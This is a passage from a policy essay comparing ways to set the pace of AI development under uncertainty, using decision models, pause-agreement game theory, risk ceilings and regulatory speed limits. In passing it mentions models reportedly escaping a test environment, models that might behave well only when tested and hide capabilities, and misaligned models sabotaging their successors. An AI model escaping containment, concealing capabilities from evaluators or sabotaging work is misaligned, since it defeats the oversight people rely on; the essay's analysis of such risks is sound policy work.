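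Under Test First, the two slow years before the test again bring a fifth of the delay risk (0.6%) and no gain in safety. The slowdown then continues only if the test finds that AI risk is high. With a perfect test, the chance of survival is

0.8 × (0.994 × 0.99) + 0.2 × (0.97 × 0.895) = 96.1%

This figure is 1.1 percentage points better than the best fixed plan's, and that gap is the value of being able to learn and change course. If the test is right only 80% of the time, both when the risk is high and when it is low, the gain falls to about half a percentage point. If it is right less than 66% of the time, waiting for the result isn't worth the delay risk, and Fast is better.

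| Chance of survival | Delay risk 1% | Delay risk 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Slow | 96.5% | 94.6% |
| Test First, 80% accurate | 96.3% | 95.5% |
| Test First, perfect test | 96.8% | 96.1% |

With a delay risk of 1%, Slow is the best fixed plan, and the result of the 80% test should not change that choice. Even after a "low" result, the remaining chance that AI risk is 21% outweighs the small danger of continuing to wait. The test would have to be right at least 89% of the time to justify speeding up.

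The two kinds of error also do different amounts of harm. With a delay risk of 3%, speeding up when AI risk is high lowers the chance of survival by 8.3 percentage points, while a false alarm lowers it by 1.9. A good test for this purpose should therefore rarely miss danger, even if it raises more false alarms.

### Which mistake is harder to undo

In the calculation, Fast is permanent and waiting is reversible. Extinction is indeed permanent, and some earlier steps are almost as hard to undo. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't recall the model once other people have copies of its weights, the numbers that make it up. Governments can lift a pause whenever they agree to, but that won't bring back the people who died waiting for a cure, and a country that lost its lead may not regain it.

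A pause could also last forever. Bostrom sees this danger in a tightly enforced ban, and Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, warn that regulation is harder to reverse than people expect. Their example is nuclear power, where they think regulatory barriers have kept reactors uncompetitive and probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution.

Suppose a slowdown, once started, has some chance of becoming permanent. If it does, people never get advanced AI, and their chance of survival is the same as under Halt, which is 94% here. The table gives the highest chance of a slowdown becoming permanent at which Test First, with the 80% test and a delay risk of 3%, is still at least as good as Fast.

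| Value of surviving without advanced AI, compared with surviving with it | Highest acceptable chance of a permanent pause |
|---|---|
| The same | 31% |
| 90% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 0.9% |

Someone who cares only about survival could accept the pause with nearly a one-in-three chance that it never ends, while someone who thinks a future without advanced AI is worth half as much as one with it should refuse the pause if that chance is 1%. Much of the dispute over irreversibility is therefore about how much humanity would lose by never building these systems.

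An expiry date makes a permanent pause less likely, because governments would have to keep renewing the pause. No similar rule can make the launch of an uncontrollable system temporary, so a mistaken launch is harder to undo than a mistaken pause. But the table shows that even a small chance of a permanent pause can outweigh the benefit of a mediocre test.

### Signposts for AI and who would read them

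Southend has had a tide gauge for over a century, but AI companies keep most of the equivalent measurements to themselves. IFP lists the information it wants them to publish about the automation of AI research, much of which could serve as signposts:

- how well the models that companies use internally perform on long and messy tasks, and how far ahead of public models they are
- how much computing power goes to experiments that AI systems designed, compared with those that people designed
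- how often people review or step in when AI systems do research tasks
- how quickly each company's models are improving, and what is driving the improvement

IFP wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to monitor these signs, with at least $84 million a year and some of its staff working inside the companies. CAISI would also draft guidelines that set thresholds for shifting resources away from automated research, with "if-then" commitments to responses chosen in advance. IFP wants the guidelines ready now but does not think current automation justifies putting them into effect.

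Even a serious warning sign could currently stay secret. According to IFP, neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to reveal that its models had escaped a test environment in July 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress that month, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

The time needed to respond varies widely. A company can stop its own work almost at once, but it may see no need to until something has gone wrong. An incident like the July escape would come too late to serve as the trigger, because containment has already failed by then.

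Governments are much slower, since laws can take years to pass. An international slowdown would also need ways to check compliance that are not ready. IFP reports that, even on optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on technology for verifying how others use their AI chips. Without this technology, governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues report that participants in RAND's exercise on a robot insurgency wanted officials to have a detailed response plan before any such crisis.

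### Preparing before the signs appear

Since responses take so long, several proposals concentrate on what to do beforehand. IFP recommends 23 low-regret measures, which it chose by five criteria. A measure should:

- target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- avoid slowing the spread of existing AI
- be cheap or useful even if automated AI research turns out to be unlikely or safe
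- put no systematic disadvantage on more cautious companies and countries
- create no regulator that someone could easily misuse

One of the measures is a federal early-warning system for new pathogens, costing $80 million a year. It easily passes the third test, because it would also detect natural outbreaks. In the running example it lowers both risks, since an engineered pandemic could come from misuse of AI or happen while the world waits for better AI. IFP adds that stronger defences raise the level of risk at which slowing down becomes necessary.

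Other items on the list depend more on one's view of the race. IFP estimates that tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines would add several months to the American lead over China, which is now about eight months. In the best case, combining several measures, including steps to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, might extend the lead to more than two years. A longer lead would give the United States more time to react to a warning. But the controls might also make China less willing to join an agreement, so anyone who thinks safety depends on such an agreement could regret them a good deal.

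Winter and Bullock go further in the same direction with what they call radical optionality. They assume that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that building the capacity for that oversight takes years. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on being able to regulate well later.

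Their measures include confidential reports to government, whistleblower protections, outside audits and rules that take effect only when a trigger occurs. They argue that the burden on companies would be negligible. They say an abandoned American reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. They also argue that people who want a ban should support these measures in the meantime, because a ban has no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

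The case for preparation is strong, but the argument for unlimited spending is too broad. Winter and Bullock say that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless would still be worth its cost, given the stakes. That would justify almost any harmless measure, so it doesn't help a government decide where to use its qualified staff and political attention, which are scarcer than money. Radical optionality also leaves the pace of AI development unchanged while governments prepare, so the option to slow down stays open only if they are ready before it is too late for slowing down to help.

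*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) proposes a strategy modelled on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop the ability to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whoever leads in AI. Frelinger and Mueller say the strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to restrict the pace. It could still affect the choice of pace, because a country that can survive being second has less reason to hurry. In the running example, success would lower the part of delay risk that comes from rivals and so make Slow more attractive.

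### Warnings that come too late or mislead

An adaptive plan fails if the agreed sign appears too late for a response. Suppose automated AI research becomes dangerous once models can complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 170 working hours. If the length of tasks they can complete doubles every seven months, a response that takes a year must begin when that length reaches about 50 hours. If it doubles every four months, the response must begin at about 20 hours. A response that takes three years must begin at about 5 hours with the slower doubling and 20 minutes with the faster one, and current models have passed both of those levels.

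Progress may also speed up just when the warning arrives. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an illustrative scenario in which a full-speed takeoff, from automating coding to surpassing human scientists in every field, lasts 18 months. AI systems take about 15 months to get halfway, so a trigger at that point would leave three months, and Gan places three quarters of the danger in those three months. The trigger would have to come much earlier, when the evidence was weaker and false alarms more likely.

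A signpost can also stop measuring what its designers intended. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, later vetoed, that would have applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock therefore want an agency to set such definitions, since it can correct them without a new law. That also makes triggers easier to weaken under pressure from industry.

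Experts can also read the same sign differently. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests suggested AI capabilities had begun improving faster with its Mythos models, while the research group Epoch AI had found no recent acceleration in its own tests as of August 2026. If a treaty had required a slowdown once progress accelerated, whether it applied would have depended on whose tests counted. There is little room for such disagreement on the Thames, where the main trigger is a count of how often the gates close.

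Testing AI systems may involve a kind of error that measuring tides does not, because a dangerous model might behave well only when tested. In the two-period example with a delay risk of 3%, a test that never raises a false alarm but sometimes passes a dangerous system must catch at least 34% of dangerous systems for the two-year wait to be worthwhile. Even a test that had caught every earlier dangerous model might fall below that threshold if later models concealed what they could do, and its past record would not help predict the drop.

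### How long an agreed pause can wait for evidence

A pause would give researchers time to look for better evidence, but Gan finds that it would become harder to maintain as it went on. In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their systems while continuing safety research. They keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months.

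If the follower starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. Catching up takes longer than the follower's six-month lag because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. If the follower starts cheating after a year, it has more chips and catches up in 8.6 months. After two years it needs only 5.7 months, although the visible gap between the countries is the same as at the start.

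The leader must detect the cheating and restart within that time. Let *w* be the time available, in months, and *m* the rate at which monitoring would uncover a secret programme, in findings per month. Both countries can keep to the pause only if some *m* satisfies

*ξ* / *w* ≤ *m* ≤ *G* / *η*

Here *G* is what a country gains from cooperating instead of racing, and *η* is the cost of monitoring. The temptation to cheat is measured by *ξ*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the gain from successful cheating to *G*. The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most that a country would pay for. As *w* shrinks, the left side grows until it passes the right. With Gan's illustrative values of 0.383 for *ξ*, 1.5 for *G* and 27 for *η*, this happens when *w* falls to 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause.

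| Assumption | Last month in which both countries would keep to the pause |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month advance is decisive | 12.4 |
| Both carry out the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, after which the planned restart comes too soon for cheating to succeed |
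| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower is six months behind but has as much computing power | Never |

Test First needs two years to produce its result, which is already longer than the main example allows. The AI Futures Project's plan includes a five-year pause. An agreement could last longer if it also limited the number of chips, because the growing stock of chips shortens the time to catch up. In Gan's equations, that time would stop shrinking if the stock were frozen. Such a limit conflicts with IFP's advice to build more American data centres and power supplies. More American chips would also give China less time to respond if the United States cheated.

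The dates deserve little trust because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration. The main example also treats being overtaken temporarily as a decisive loss, although the leader in that scenario would still reach the most advanced systems first. Monitoring that is just enough to deter cheating would detect it in time in only 32% of cases, so a country that cheated anyway would probably succeed.

The result also depends on how risky AI is. In the main example, a race ends in catastrophe 40% of the time and cooperation does 10% of the time. Gan also tries the full-speed scenario, where a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At first the leader would then rather stay paused than restart the race, so its threat to restart it isn't credible and the agreement can't hold. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the agreement becomes workable from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If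 a full-speed takeoff carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the countries gain so little from cooperating that they would stop paying for monitoring almost immediately. A pause meant to measure AI risk could therefore collapse because of what researchers found.

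## Risk ceilings, deadlines and speed limits

Adaptive plans fail when a warning comes too late or nobody trusts it. In 2026 several economists looked instead for rules for the pace of AI development that would meet a stated guarantee even if the unknowns turned out badly. They judge each rule by its worst case, as in maximin, but consider a narrower set of unknowns, such as how much protection safety research will produce.

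### Four ways to slow a company down

Some of this work starts from options that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, a week after the open letter from AI employees. It wants the US government to be ready to slow the leading companies from about the time AI fully automates coding. The group would begin with the easiest option and work towards the better ones.

The easiest option is a temporary pause. Companies would have to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers, leaving none to train new ones. They could still stockpile training data, and their engineers could still make models cheaper to run. The group regards the pause as a stopgap.

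The government could instead set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research because much work serves both. The group therefore wants companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used its safety share to improve its own models would then bear the whole expense while giving competitors the benefits. However, companies may keep their best methods out of work they have to publish, making the research less relevant to their real systems. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it once the arrangement works.

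Instead of minimum shares, companies could limit the models they use for AI research to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule has little effect if AI contributes little to AI research, so sceptics of self-improving AI would lose little by accepting it. If AI does speed up its own development, the lag slows progress a great deal. It also delays when a misaligned model could sabotage work on its successor.

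The group's favourite option is a cap on the risk itself, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk in advance, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. The group admits that 1% is enormous compared with the risk allowed under American aviation rules, which is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It also warns that companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and that a hostile government could use the assessors' subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. Minimum shares are harder to abuse because they apply equally to every company.

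A cap on risk does not limit how long development takes. The group expects the United States to keep its lead for only about a year if American frontier development halts, so a regulator who adopts the cap will also want a limit on delay.

### A ceiling on danger and a deadline on delay

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by Gan, works out when a regulator can promise both a ceiling on risk and a deadline for development. Gan models the AI Futures Project's takeoff, which takes 18 months at full speed. In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, these get 45%, 50% and 5%, and the company's total computing power doubles every six months. Capability research speeds up as AI models improve, because they help with it.

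Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *s*, that makes every later model less dangerous. Gan measures danger by the hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it has not struck already:

hazard = (hazard of running the current model + hazard of training a stronger one) × e^(−*s*)

The terms in brackets are state risk and step risk. Adding 0.69 to *s* halves both. The hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1. By the end of a full-speed takeoff it reaches 1.2 a month, which means about a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month.

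Nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, which Gan calls its productivity. Gan derives a reference value from the AI Futures Project's judgement that its preferred rules would cut the risk of takeover from 75% to 40%. If those rules amount to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff, a month of research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The productivity figures below are multiples of this value.

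The ceiling in Gan's scenario is a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies, or about 1.6% each. At full speed, the companies would exceed it after 13 months. The deadline requires every level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, since a rival could overtake at any level. The regulator has to choose a rule before learning the productivity, and the rule must meet both the ceiling and the deadline at every productivity the regulator can't rule out.

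With no safety knowledge at all, merely running the final model carries a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. To bring it down to the ceiling, *s* has to reach at least

ln(2.82 / 0.0492) = 4.05

which is nearly six halvings. Safety research has diminishing returns in the model, so raising its share from 5% to 100% of computing power makes it only 2.74 times as fast. At the reference productivity, *s* can then grow by at most 0.236 a month, and compliance takes at least

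4.05 / 0.236 = 17.2 months

If productivity is *v* times the reference value, the minimum becomes 17.2/*v* months. The deadline allows 30 months in total, 18 for the takeoff and 12 for delay. However a rule orders the research, both promises can therefore hold only if 17.2/*v* is at most 30, which requires *v* to be at least 0.57. Even 0.57 is optimistic, because the calculation assumes a company can devote all its resources to safety for 30 months and still build the final model.

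### Learn, then replay

Gan also describes a rule that does work at slightly higher productivity. For a year the company puts all its computing power into safety research and doesn't make its models more capable. It then follows the full-speed path exactly, one year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it can repeat the original capability research with 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and put the other 87.5% into safety research.

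Under this "learn-then-replay" rule, the company can keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. This threshold is higher than 0.57 mainly because the company resumes training stronger models, and the step risk doubles the hazard at the end. The company then needs one more halving, which raises the required *s* to 4.74. At a productivity of 0.69, the year of learning provides 1.96 of this and the replay the other 2.78. Nobody yet knows whether another rule would work between 0.57 and 0.69.

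The chance of catastrophe during the takeoff is then 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. If anything, this comparison understates how much riskier full speed is, because the 75% assumes the reference productivity, at which the replay leaves a risk of only 2%.

Customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose all the value they would have received in the first two years but only 13% of the value over five years, because services grow so fast that most of the value comes near the end. The rule is harder to carry out than the 13% suggests, since someone would have to finance companies that earn nothing from their models for two and a half years. If a regulator could rule out any productivity below the reference value, the company could instead learn for 7.5 months and keep serving customers during the replay. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the five-year value, though still about half of the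 value from the first two years, and the remaining risk would be 8%.

The rule also relies on early safety knowledge to protect against later models. If half of that knowledge goes out of date over the takeoff, the replay needs a productivity of 1.07, which is above the reference value. Gan also tests the case that Bostrom and the AI Futures Project make for slowing down later, using 12-month pauses in which the company moves its research computing power to safety. If better models triple productivity over the takeoff, pausing at the start is still best. If half the early knowledge also goes out of date, the best time to start is month 9.2, when a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for a pause at the start. Waiting therefore gains about three points, even under assumptions that favour it. Waiting can also break the ceiling before the pause begins, and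 later research cannot undo that.

### How far to trust the numbers

The inputs are judgements, nearly all from the AI Futures Project's worked example or Gan's own assumptions. Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, but also lowered the ceiling in proportion, from 0.0492 a month to 0.0102, 0.0037 and 0.0018. Safety research therefore had to cut the risk by the same proportion each time, and the two limits stayed at 0.57 and 0.69. If the full-speed risk were 10% and the regulator kept the original ceiling, the same arithmetic would give a minimum productivity of 0.21 instead of 0.57. With a 36-month takeoff, the limits fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but the replay loses 43% of five-year services.

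Productivity is the hardest input to defend. McAleese guessed that a year of alignment research would lower AI risk by one percentage point, which is a productivity of about 0.03 in Gan's units, a twentieth of the minimum. The two figures may both be reasonable, since McAleese was thinking of human researchers in 2022, while Gan's takeoff begins with AI that can do all the coding. Still, a regulator who could not rule out 0.03 could not promise to meet both this risk ceiling and this deadline. Gan's guarantee depends on the lowest credible productivity, just as minimax regret depended on the highest credible risks.

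The ceiling also guarantees less safety than it seems to. If the hazard stayed at 0.0492 a month for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly more than at full speed. The replay leaves much less risk only because its hazard stays far below the ceiling until near the end. A limit on the total hazard would cap the overall chance of catastrophe, which is what people care about, though the regulator would need just as much safety research to stay within it.

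Gan also compares the AI Futures Project's options and adds a pause in which research computing power goes to safety. The table shows how many percentage points each rule takes off the chance of catastrophe when it uses exactly a year of delay. The risk at full speed is 75% in every column, and a minus sign means the rule makes catastrophe more likely.

| Rule | Productivity 0.25 | Productivity 1 | Productivity 1.5 |
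|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 15.3 | 58.6 | 68.1 |
| Pause, with research computing power moved to safety | 20.8 | 54.8 | 65.5 |
| Pause, with all computing power for customers | 6.4 | 12.3 | 16.7 |
| Lag on the models used for research | −12.1 | 6.8 | 20.3 |
| Ceiling on hazard | −24.5 | 10.5 | 60.1 |

The ceiling, which the AI Futures Project prefers, does worst when safety research is weak. It slows a company only once the hazard nears the limit, late in the takeoff, when the models are already dangerous to run. If research then adds little protection, each extra month adds more danger than it removes. Minimum shares slow the company from the start, when its models are safer. They also fix the dates in advance, whereas the delay under a ceiling depends on how productive research is. A company held to the scenario's ceiling would need 25 months of delay at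 half the reference productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

The ceiling does poorly partly because of how Gan's company complies with it. The company slows down just enough to meet the limit each month and moves the spare research capacity to safety. A company that prepared early, as in the replay, would do much better under the same ceiling. The AI Futures Project expects companies to withdraw misbehaving models as well.

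If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points and the lag raises it by 16.8. A year's pause at the start still lowers it by 4.7, because the company restarts with more computing power and spends less time with each dangerous model. That result assumes that the danger of training grows only in proportion to speed. If it grows faster, as people worried about a hardware overhang fear, the quick restart could increase the risk.

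### Speed limits

Gan's regulator is unsure how well safety research works. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) consider a regulator who doesn't know what the company will find out. Companies learn by doing, because a larger system can reveal dangers that a smaller one didn't have, but this is risky because nobody can take the technology back afterwards. They also learn by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear, but waiting postpones the benefits.

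In the model, the technology is either good or bad for society, and more of it brings more benefit or more harm. The company captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm, so it is at least as eager to go ahead as society would be with the same information. The regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid any path of development. It looks for the policy with the best worst-case result, however the company might learn in private and whatever interests of this kind it has.

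An adaptive speed limit sets the highest level of technology allowed at each date and changes as the regulator learns more. Below the limit, there is no tax or subsidy. To choose the limit, the regulator works out what it would do if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information.

Suppose fully deploying a technology brings society a gain of 1 a year if it is good and a loss of 2 a year if it is bad, and deployment cannot be reversed. The chance that it is bad is 30%, and a year of waiting will reveal the answer. Over two years, deploying at once is worth 0.2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.7, because society then deploys only a good technology. The best speed limit for society is therefore zero in the first year, with full deployment allowed in the second if the technology is good. A company that receives the full gain but bears only a quarter of the harm would not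 wait, because it expects 1.1 from deploying at once and 0.7 from waiting.

First, no policy can guarantee a better result than direct control, because the company may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and in that case no other policy can beat it. Second, a speed limit never does worse than direct control. The company can't exceed the limit, and it will choose to go slower only if its private information gives it a reason for caution. Since the company is more eager than society to go fast, any reason strong enough to slow it down would also lead society to prefer the slower pace.

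Some other policies offer the same guarantee, but a regulator would later want to abandon them. These policies must set the same limit, but they may also pay the company to move up to it. Removing those payments halfway would make the company more willing to stop early, which can only help society. The plain speed limit is time-consistent, meaning that it never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that it is the only time-consistent policy with the full guarantee, provided the technology has a finite number of levels. Time consistency matters in practice because governments can't bind their successors, and a company that expects the rules to change may act now to influence them.

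The guarantee holds whatever the company might learn, but it depends on the initial probability of danger that the regulator and company share (their shared prior), such as the 30% in the example. If that figure fell below 20%, the best first-year limit would jump from zero to full deployment. People whose estimates of AI risk differ by orders of magnitude would therefore set very different limits, and the theorem provides no way to choose among those limits.

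Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that the company knows at least as much as the regulator. That is realistic for how the company's own models behave, but less so if judging the dangers requires secret intelligence about rivals or terrorists. In an extension of their model, waiting also gives people time to make a bad technology safe, much as delay lowers AI risk in the running example. The speed limit's guarantee still holds if the regulator accounts for this benefit when setting the limit.

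The earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) allows only learning by doing. The best rule in its model is a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax as research advances, and a hard quota. The fee raises revenue, which the regulator values, unlike the regulator in the 2026 model. Because there is no extra tax below the quota, a company that finds bad news has every reason to act on it.

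There is no limit to how badly a tax on each unit of research can perform, though it seems gentler than a hard quota. The worst case is a technology that would do its harm in a sudden disaster. As research advances without one, the company gains just enough optimism to continue, while society, with the same belief, would want to stop. The quota stops the company anyway. This worst case is plausible for AI, because a series of models without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the safety of a much stronger model. If the regulator also learns, the best quota changes with its beliefs, as in the 2026 result. The quota limits only how far research goes, while the speed limit also controls how soon it gets there.

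### Rivals who respond

The companies in Gan's model and in Koh and Sanguanmoo's don't face a rival that reacts to them. Gan's deadline stands in for a rival, but the ceiling doesn't limit the danger from the rival's own systems. Roussel and colleagues include the rival in their model, in which two states each choose once whether to race or pause. Racing makes a state faster, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control and both states suffer a catastrophe. A state that pauses is slower but may still win, and if it does, it wins safely. In the winner-takes-all version, a safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, and each state loses *C* in a catastrophe.

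If the states are evenly matched and the better-placed state usually wins, the formulas imply that a joint pause is stable once *C* is above 1.6. Pausing while the other side races makes sense only if *C* is above 8.9. Between those values, each state wants to pause if the other does, but fears being the only one to pause.

A clear lead changes this. A leader that would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice prefers to pause, even if the laggard does not, once *C* is above 1.4. The laggard keeps racing against a paused leader until *C* is above 3.6. The next table, also calculated from their formulas, shows the effect of a lone pause.

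| | Evenly matched | Pausing state has a clear lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if both race | 15% | 15% |
| Chance of catastrophe if one pauses alone | 12.3% | 5.7% |
| Chance that this state loses if both race | 50% | 12% |
| Chance that this state loses if it pauses alone | 82% | 38% |

A unilateral slowdown therefore helps most when the state that slows down is far enough ahead to win anyway. Between equals, it mostly lets the side that is taking risks win. A higher risk from racing doesn't make pausing alone easier, because in this model the racer gains speed by giving up safety. If racing carried a 40% risk instead of 15%, a joint pause between equals would be stable at a *C* of only 0.2, but pausing alone would require a *C* of 39.

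The AI Futures Project defends an American slowdown partly by arguing that the United States could speed up again if China caught up. A model in which each state chooses only once can't include that option, or the possibility that a rival sees a pause and pauses too. Several company leaders say they would follow a pause. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support one if every competitor paused too, and Amodei agreed.

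*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from those remarks and models two companies that advance until they choose to stop for good. Each company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Only further advances create risk, so the risk ends when both have stopped. The model has no safety research, so stopping avoids risk but doesn't provide time to reduce it.

If each company immediately sees when the other stops, both will have stopped by the point where the hazard equals the percentage gain in profit from advancing further while the rival stands still. A company that stops at that point knows that its rival will notice and will no longer gain by continuing. If it stops earlier, the rival continues alone because the extra profit is still worth the hazard.

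Slow detection can destroy this result. When a company takes too long to learn that its rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which both race forever, since neither gains by stopping first, and catastrophe is then certain. With a constant hazard, stopping first is better than racing forever if the average time to detection is below

(*h* − *g* + *e*) / (*d* × *g*)

Here *h* is the hazard, *g* is the rate at which a company's own advance raises its profit, *e* is the rate at which its rival's advance lowers it, and *d* is the discount rate. Fudenberg and Koh's example sets *h* = 1, *g* = 0.5, *e* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.1. If the unit of time is a year, detection can take up to 15 years on average. The limit is this long because the example is so dangerous, with a 63% chance of catastrophe in each year of racing. At a hazard of 0.55, the limit drops to six years.

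Trust also matters, because a company may suspect that its rival would never stop. Suppose detection takes two years on average and the other values stay as in the example. If the chance that the rival is willing to stop is below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to catastrophe. Between 9% and 17%, two willing companies can agree to stop immediately, but they may also end up racing. Above 17%, a willing company does better by stopping first.

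Faster detection reassures a company that stops first, but it also means a company loses less by racing on until it sees that its rival has stopped. If the chance that the rival is willing to stop is about 8%, a simultaneous stop is possible when detection takes more than about 2.3 years, but not when detection is somewhat faster. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection takes less than about seven months. In that example, inspectors who cut the detection time from three years to one would remove the only peaceful outcome, and they would have to cut it to less than about seven months to restore one.

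## Whether to give up single probabilities

Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives, object that every method so far relies on rough judgements of probability. An analyst using minimax regret has to leave out an AI risk of 99% as not credible. Info-gap theory needs a best estimate to start from, and robust decision making gives more weight to whichever futures the analyst samples more densely. Gan's regulator has to decide which levels of productivity to rule out. A Bayesian would state these judgements openly, as numbers that others can criticise, and then choose the pace with the best expected value.

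### The case for one set of probabilities

The main theoretical argument for keeping single probabilities comes from Savage, who also proposed minimax regret. In 1954 he listed six conditions on preferences and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if maximising expected utility under a single set of probabilities. (Utility measures how much they value each outcome.) The most disputed condition is the sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two options should depend only on the futures where their outcomes differ. Heal and Millner (2015), in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, illustrate it with a bet on a horse. If the horse wins, you go to Paris or London, whichever you picked beforehand, and if it loses, you go to Rome. Replacing Rome with Los Angeles should not change your choice between Paris and London. Maximin can break this principle because it ranks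 options only by their worst outcomes. If two options do equally badly in one terrible future, their differences in other futures don't affect the ranking.

A government can also use probabilities to estimate the value of information. If it spreads its belief evenly on a log scale over the ranges used earlier, with *r* at one half, Slow gives a 94.6% chance of survival. Learning both risks exactly before choosing would raise this to 95.4%. Learning AI risk alone would add 0.56 percentage points, and learning delay risk alone would add 0.30, so the government should put more of its research budget into measuring AI risk. A worst-case rule is much less useful for this because it leaves out how often the new information would change the choice.

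A committee can also average its members' probabilities, so that every estimate counts and a single extreme scenario doesn't decide the matter alone. People can always make a best guess. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote, concedes that the evidence on climate change does not determine the probabilities, but still advises governments to "stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded".

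### What one number leaves out

Savage's conditions require a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another, but they don't determine which probabilities to hold. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that every published estimate of the chance of doom is a subjective probability, which describes someone's confidence rather than a frequency. Someone who puts the chance at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 99% can both be consistent. In the running example, the arbitrary part of the prior (the probabilities held before any new evidence) determined the result. Slow won when the prior allowed AI risk to be as high as 50%, and Fast won when it allowed no more than 10%.

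Averaging doesn't remove the arbitrariness. If the superforecasters' 0.38%, the median researcher's 10% and the AI Futures Project's 75% get equal weight, the ordinary average is 28%, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from the highest estimate. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, another standard method, gives 9.8%. If the delay risk is 10%, Slow is better under the first average and Fast is better under the second. Either average also hides how far apart the three estimates are.

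Heal and Millner raise a similar complaint about climate policy. They quote the economists Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, who doubt that anyone can say whether the chance of a Democratic president in six years' time is 62.4% or 53.7%. Picking a number would be "akin to pretending that we know something that we don't". An expected-value calculation treats a 15.5% risk that engineers have measured for decades the same as a 15.5% risk found by averaging two laboratory heads' estimates of 1% and 30%. Bayesians reply that the difference appears later, since new evidence should move the average much more than the measured figure, and the value of information reflects this. They are right, but this doesn't affect a choice that somebody has to make today with no chance to learn first.

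Track records can justify averaging several forecasts into a single probability. Election forecasters, for example, give more weight to pollsters who have been accurate before. Heal and Millner argue that climate economists can't do this with their models, because the world has not yet warmed enough to separate the good models from the bad. Forecasts about superintelligence have no track record, so they can't be weighted by past accuracy either.

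*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that probabilistic reasoning about the most advanced AI loses much of its meaning because nobody can list everything that might happen. It still recommends imagining catastrophes systematically and then estimating a loss and a probability for each, which suggests that it is hard to tell policymakers anything useful without some probabilities.

Heal and Millner grant that a reasonable person might keep Savage's conditions and accept made-up probabilities as necessary for consistency. They would limit this approach to private decisions, decisions with small effects, and cases where good data supply the probabilities. When the future of humanity is at stake and the models disagree, they consider this approach "at best bold, and at worst dishonest".

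### Whether robustness is probability under another name

Mogensen and Thorstad, philosophers at Oxford, examine the rule that RDM's developers often recommend, to pick the option that does well enough across the widest range of possibilities. They call it robust satisficing. The rule is appealing because a policy that is optimal under someone's best-guess probabilities may be disastrous under others that the evidence hasn't excluded, and it seems unwise to ignore those other probabilities.

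But finding the "widest" range requires a way to measure ranges. Starr's domain criterion, which inspired RDM's developers, gives equal weight to every possible assignment of probabilities to the futures. Those weights look like probabilities of probabilities, which Savage argued reduce to a single probability. If a committee gives half its weight to an AI risk of 1% and half to 30%, the average is 15.5%, and the committee could have used that figure from the start.

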